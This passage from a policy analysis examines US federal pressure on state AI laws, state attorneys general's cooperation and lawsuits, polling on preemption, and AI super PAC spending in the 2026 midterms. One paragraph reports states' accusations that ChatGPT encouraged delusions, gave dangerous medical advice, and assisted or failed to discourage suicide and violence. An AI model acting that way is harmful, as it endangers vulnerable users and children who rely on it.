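The new law may have influenced Congress. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, thought it "probably not a coincidence" that Obernolte and Trahan released their draft so soon after the Illinois vote. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* argued that people who had spent a year blocking federal rules had helped bring about laws like this one. If so, the administration's pressure led to more state regulation, though Illinois legislators might well have passed the bill anyway.

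**New York** weakened its law. The week Trump signed the December order, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the RAISE Act's text with language copied from California's SB 53, according to Transformer's *We're in the dumbest timeline*. The version she signed kept some differences from SB 53, such as a shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

Industry pressure is a better explanation for Hochul's decision to copy SB 53 than a wish to avoid the task force, although the timing looks suspicious. Washington already regarded SB 53 as a top target, so copying it would have been a strange way to escape attention. Leading the Future, the largest AI industry super PAC, had announced in November that it would oppose the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor in the State Assembly. Hochul may also have agreed with companies that two large states should have similar rules,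 and her change did reduce the patchwork of state rules.

**Utah** is the clearest case of federal pressure on a single bill. The state regulated mental health chatbots in 2025. In 2026, Republican state representative Doug Fiefia sponsored HB 286, which would have required developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue to publish plans for dealing with catastrophic risks and risks to children. The catastrophic-risk requirement was much like the one in California's act. In February, the White House told Utah that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. Transformer reported that Sacks was thought to be behind the opposition.

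Fiefia replied politely that protecting children should be common ground. Governor Spencer Cox called it "preposterous" for the federal government to tell Utah to back off. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group that favored the bill, thought the White House wanted to make such laws "as painful as possible" for Republican legislators. In October, AEI counted only California, New York and Illinois as having enacted oversight of the most powerful models, so HB 286 doesn't appear to have become law. White House opposition may not have been the cause, since many bills fail and legislators could have had other objections.

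White House officials had also pressed Republicans in Nebraska and Tennessee, whose bills ended up covering only chatbots. Only one legislator, Ken Yager of Tennessee, seems to have publicly attributed a change to the administration.

| State and its governing party | Bill | Outcome | Pressure on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Democratic | RAISE Act | Weakened in December 2025, then signed | Industry campaign against its sponsor |
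| Utah, Republican | HB 286 | Apparently not enacted | White House opposition |
| Nebraska, Republican | Transparency bill | Cut back to chatbots | White House contact with legislators |
| Tennessee, Republican | Transparency bill | Cut back to chatbots | White House call, according to the sponsor |
| Illinois, Democratic | SB 315 | Enacted in 2026 | None known from the White House |
| California, Democratic | SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed in September 2026 | None known from the White House |

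The states that retreated under federal pressure were Republican, while the Democratic states at greater risk of a lawsuit mostly pressed ahead. Fear of the task force would probably have produced the opposite pattern. Republican legislators have more reason to care what Trump's staff think of them, since a hostile president can hurt them in primaries. Officials could have made the same calls without the task force, though the possibility of a lawsuit may have made the calls more persuasive.

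Colorado is a partial exception. Democrats there repealed the law that Trump had named, but the push to change it began before his order.

Companies also applied pressure. In February Meta launched two more super PACs for state elections, one backing each party, which brought its groups' combined budget to $65 million. The new groups first spent money in Illinois and Texas, where Meta also faced opposition to its data centers. Illinois still passed SB 315 three months later, though it is unclear whether the spending was meant to stop that bill. Transformer suspected that donors and the White House together could get legislators to weaken or drop bills. When both want the same change, it is usually impossible to tell which of them caused it.

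### Attorneys general acting together

State attorneys general worked across party lines more consistently than legislators did. In November 2025, Jeff Jackson of North Carolina and Derek Brown of Utah formed an AI group to identify new risks, develop basic safeguards for AI developers and give the states a permanent forum. The Utah Attorney General's Office announced that OpenAI and Microsoft had joined as partners. The group has so far relied on cooperation, and its safeguards wouldn't be binding unless a state adopted them. Because the safeguards would be the same everywhere, the group could, if successful, reduce the differences between states without federal preemption.

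The 26 attorneys general who wrote to Congress in September 2026 wanted federal regulation too. They asked for safety and transparency in the design of AI systems and for development at "an intentional pace". But Keith Ellison of Minnesota, who signed the letter while defending his state's nudification ban against xAI, said that Congress must not preempt state AI rules and must let state attorneys general enforce federal rules, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office. The letter had fewer signers than the 40 attorneys general who opposed the moratorium in 2025, but this doesn't show that support for state regulation had fallen, because some who oppose preemption may not want Congress to regulate AI either.

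Their agreement across parties is less surprising given that preemption would take power away from every state attorney general and from the legislators who wrote to Congress in June. Their opposition is good evidence that state officials of both parties want to keep their authority over AI, but weaker evidence that states regulate AI well.

On 14 October, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, less than a year after the company joined Jackson and Brown's group. Florida, a Republican state, had sued it in June. The states accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. They also say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections"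 and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry.

A state may not need an AI law to sue a company for misleading its customers, because ordinary consumer protection law covers false claims about a product. The task force could get a state's chatbot law struck down without affecting such a suit. The June draft in Congress might not have stopped one either, since it covered laws about developing models, not the promises companies make when selling them.

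## Polls and the November 2026 elections

Public opinion on blocking state AI laws depends heavily on how pollsters ask the question. Most people side with the states in most polls about blocking these laws, but most also prefer a single national policy when the alternative is fifty separate ones. No published poll seems to have named the task force or asked whether people had heard of the dispute.

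### One pollster, two opposite results

Morning Consult polled registered voters twice in four weeks, for sponsors on opposite sides of the issue. The earlier poll, *National Tracking Poll* (2025), was for TechNet, a technology trade group. On 22–24 November, 1,978 voters were asked to choose between "a single national development policy" for AI and "50 individual states mandating their own development policies". They preferred the national policy by 71% to 29%.

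The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, paid for the later poll, *National Tracking Poll* (2026). On 17–19 December the pollster told 1,800 voters that Trump had signed an order that "restricts states from enacting their own laws" on AI. It then asked whether states should be able to pass AI laws to address local needs, or the government should prohibit such laws so that companies don't face a patchwork of laws. This time 57% sided with the states, 24% wanted to prohibit state AI laws, and 18% weren't sure.

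Support for state laws was 28 points higher in the December poll than in TechNet's. The gap is even larger if "not sure" answers, which TechNet's question didn't allow, are excluded. Among December respondents who gave an opinion, 70% favored the states, nearly the reverse of TechNet's result.

Both sponsors framed their polls in their own favor. TechNet's pollster first asked voters how worried they were about China winning the AI race, and whether they agreed that a national standard would keep the country competitive. The Tech Oversight poll first mentioned a White House dinner for technology executives, and it misdescribed the order, which doesn't stop states from enacting laws. But it did include the administration's main argument about a patchwork of state laws.

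The two results do not necessarily conflict, because someone can want a national policy and still object to stopping the states before there is one. In May 2025, 73% of voters wanted both the states and the federal government to regulate AI, according to Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*. TechNet also asked who should decide on AI laws, and 49% of its respondents chose Congress while only 17% chose the president, so even this poll gives little support to an executive order.

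### Other polls on state authority

Two YouGov polls from November 2025 also gave very different results. The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Reject AI Preemption in NDAA 3-to-1* reported that 57% of voters opposed and 19% supported "adding a provision to a military spending bill" to block state AI regulation. Only a plurality of Trump voters were opposed (43%, with 25% in favor and 32% unsure), but the institute, which opposes preemption, announced "majorities across parties".

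YouGov (2025) asked 14,928 adults simply whether the federal government should block state AI laws. About a third said yes, about a third said no, and 30% weren't sure. Some of the opposition in the institute's poll may therefore have been to using a defense bill to block those laws, though the samples also differed.

Demand Progress (2025), another opponent of preemption, found that voters opposed a bill blocking state AI laws by 52% to 35%. Republicans opposed it by only 47% to 41%. The group's press release, *As Democratic Leader Jeffries Keeps Quiet*, said that 79% of independents wanted Democratic leaders to fight the bill. But the pollster asked that question only of people who had called themselves Democrats, so the figure can't represent independents in general.

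The most useful question offered more than two choices. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that half of likely voters would let states regulate until Congress passes federal rules, 20% would let them do so indefinitely, and 16% (20% of Republicans) would bar them from regulating. The institute added the first two groups together and concluded that 70% wanted states to keep some authority. It could as fairly have added the first and third and concluded that two-thirds would accept federal rules eventually replacing state ones. The first group's position is close to that of the critics who objected mainly to the lack of a federal replacement.

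Polls on who should oversee AI show little enthusiasm for the states. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 52% of adults wanted the federal government to take the lead on regulating AI, while only 15% wanted the states to. More Democrats (57%) than Republicans (47%) favored federal leadership. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported that in a Fox News poll days after Trump signed the December order, the most common choice was the technology industry itself, at 28%.

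| Fieldwork | Poll | Sample | Result | Not sure | Party split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Institute for Family Studies, by YouGov | Voters | 57% against blocking states through a defense bill, 19% for | 24% | Trump voters 43–25 against; Harris voters 70–14 against |
| 22–24 November 2025 | TechNet, by Morning Consult | 1,978 registered voters | 71% for one national policy, 29% for state policies | Not offered | |
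| 26 November 2025 | YouGov | 14,928 adults | About a third each for and against blocking states | 30% | |
| December 2025 | Demand Progress | Voters | 52% against a bill blocking states, 35% for | 12% | Republicans 47–41 against; Democrats 57–30 against |
| 12–15 December 2025 | Fox News (2025) | 1,001 registered voters | Who should regulate: industry 28%, states 26%, Congress 24%, president 11% | | |
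| 17–19 December 2025 | Tech Oversight Project, by Morning Consult | 1,800 registered voters | 57% would let states pass laws, 24% would prohibit them | 18% | |
| 17 February–20 March 2026 | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 1,330 adults | 52% want federal leadership, 15% state | 33% | Federal: Democrats 57%, Republicans 47% |
| 10–11 June 2026 | AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters | 50% would let states act until Congress does, 20% indefinitely, 16% never | About 14% gave none of these answers | 20% of Republicans would bar state laws |

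In the polls that report how many people were unsure, the share ranged from 12% to 33%. Many of those who gave an opinion had probably never considered the question before the pollster asked, which would help explain why the wording mattered so much.

The public also shares some of the critics' suspicions. In the Tech Oversight Project poll, 49% of respondents said Big Tech benefits most when the president makes AI policy, and 3% said small businesses do. This suggests that the administration hasn't persuaded many people that it is acting for start-ups, though it doesn't show that the donor charge is true.

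### What the campaign money bought

Democrats won the midterms of 3 November 2026 by a wide margin. *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, a 17 November briefing by the law firm WilmerHale, reported that they led by 256 seats to 169 in the House and 55 to 44 in the Senate, with a few seats still undecided.

Super PACs focused on AI had spent $72.3 million by 6 November, according to Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, who used Transformer's tracker of campaign filings. Groups that favor light regulation spent $27.9 million of this, and groups that want stricter rules spent $44.4 million. (The total of $250 million in White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, is mostly cryptocurrency money.)

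The AI industry has funded both sides of the dispute over AI regulation. Leading the Future, the main group for light regulation and federal preemption, received $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and another $25 million from Greg and Anna Brockman. Anthropic gave $40 million to the nonprofit arm of Public First, the largest network on the other side.

The race that came closest to a vote on state AI regulation was a Democratic primary in New York City. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, lost it to Micah Lasher in June. The two networks spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing Bores, out of $50.7 million in all the primaries, according to an Intercept analysis summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, won a House seat in San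 Francisco with Public First's support. Both laws are among the administration's main targets, and both cities are very Democratic.

The Intercept found that by late October only 5% of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. In those races, Leading the Future put the most money behind Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Estimates of the industry money supporting her range from $3.2 million to $4.8 million. She lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline".

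Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, counts only one competitive defeat for Leading the Future, in South Carolina. Gage also counts defeats in Montana and North Carolina. The counts may differ partly because of how each treats primary spending. According to White, the group spent its $509,000 on Laurie Buckhout of North Carolina during her primary.

The results for the candidates whom Gage names follow party lines closely.

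| Network | Democrats it backed | Republicans it backed |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, for light regulation | Won: Jared Moskowitz (Florida) | Lost: Darline Graham (South Carolina), Aaron Flint (Montana), Laurie Buckhout (North Carolina) |
| Public First, for stricter rules | Won: Manny Rutinel (Colorado), Brian Poindexter (Ohio), Bob Brooks (Pennsylvania), Scott Wiener (California) | Won: Pete Ricketts (Nebraska). Lost: Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer (Texas), Rhett Marques (Alabama), Scott Singer (Florida) |

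Democrats won and Republicans lost in 12 of these 13 results, while the side favoring stricter rules won in only eight. In Florida's 25th district, the Democrat backed by Leading the Future beat the Republican backed by Public First.

Two smaller groups that attack candidates friendly to the industry, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, claimed that all 11 of their targets lost. Both groups counted Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so the targets were ten people. Nine were Republicans, in a very bad year for their party. The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat. The national swing can't explain his defeat, so it is the best evidence that these groups changed a result, though it is only one race.

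### Whether voters rejected preemption

Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts" (quoted in Stan, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan, who has her own AI bill, argued that voters had backed AI guardrails (*Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, 2026). Even if both are right, support for stricter rules doesn't necessarily show whether voters want Congress or the states to write them.

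Soon after the December order, Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach* predicted that AI would become a key issue and argued that Trump had set the campaign's dividing lines. AI did become an issue, but the debate was mostly not about state authority over it. According to WilmerHale, candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, utility bills blamed on data centers, and children's use of chatbots. No prominent candidate in the general election seems to have made preemption a central theme.

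Voters were clearest about data centers, opposing the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, by Gage's count. These measures concerned construction, which the December order mostly excluded from the federal law it called for. Someone could vote against a nearby data center and still want one national rule for AI models.

How much AI affected the other results is disputed. In an NBC exit poll cited by Gage, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributed the Democrats' victories partly to anxiety about AI. But the exit poll combined AI with data centers, and an issue can matter to people without changing how they vote. As recently as April, a Fox News (2026) poll found voters almost evenly split over which party would handle AI better, with Democrats ahead 51% to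 46%.

Hashim concluded that AI didn't seem to have decided votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. That is more convincing, given how closely the results followed party lines. The polls are better evidence than the election that many voters dislike preemption, but they mostly show opposition to blocking state laws with nothing to replace them.

### What the new Congress can do

Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027. Their committee chairs can then hold hearings and issue subpoenas without Trump's signature. Jamie Raskin of Maryland is in line to lead the House Judiciary Committee, which oversees the Justice Department, according to Morrison Foerster's *What a Democratic Congress Means for Oversight in 2027* (2026). He could ask how many lawyers have worked on state AI laws, whether the task force produced the Colorado and Minnesota filings, and what contact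 the department had with xAI beforehand.

He might not get answers quickly. The law firm warns that subpoenas are hard to enforce and that the two sides usually negotiate. Criminal contempt cases depend on federal prosecutors, who work for the department he would be investigating.

The task force will also compete with bigger scandals for attention. WilmerHale expects Democrats to examine AI policy at the Commerce Department, the Department of War and the federal cybersecurity agency, but doesn't mention the task force. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) reports that on 23 November Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming speaker, promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of Nvidia and the Commerce Department. But WilmerHale expects questions about companies' financial ties to the administration, including gifts to the White House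 ballroom, and the answers could provide evidence on the donor charge.

Defunding the task force would be harder. It has no budget of its own, so Congress would have to bar the Justice Department from spending any money on challenging state AI laws, much as Markey proposed in 2025. No Democratic leader seems to have promised such a ban. The outgoing Congress had until 11 December to settle government funding, according to WilmerHale's *Lame Duck, High Stakes* (2026), so Democrats' first chance to pass one as the majority will come in 2027.

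Trump would have to sign such a ban, as he would any new AI law. He might find the ban harder to veto if it were part of a large funding bill, because a veto could leave the department without money. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats with 55 seats would need five Republicans. To override a veto, Democrats would need two-thirds of each chamber, and on the mid-November count they were 12 senators and 34 representatives short.

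Hashim expects Congress to pass a strong AI bill, with narrower preemption, in the first few months of 2027. He thinks the defeat makes Trump more likely to sign it, though he admits that with Trump "nothing is certain".

The state elections may affect the task force sooner. Democrats won most of the governors' races, including those in Texas and Georgia. White House pressure over state AI bills had worked mainly on Republicans, and the new Democratic governors have much less reason to give in to it. If their states pass more AI laws, the administration will have to rely more on lawsuits.
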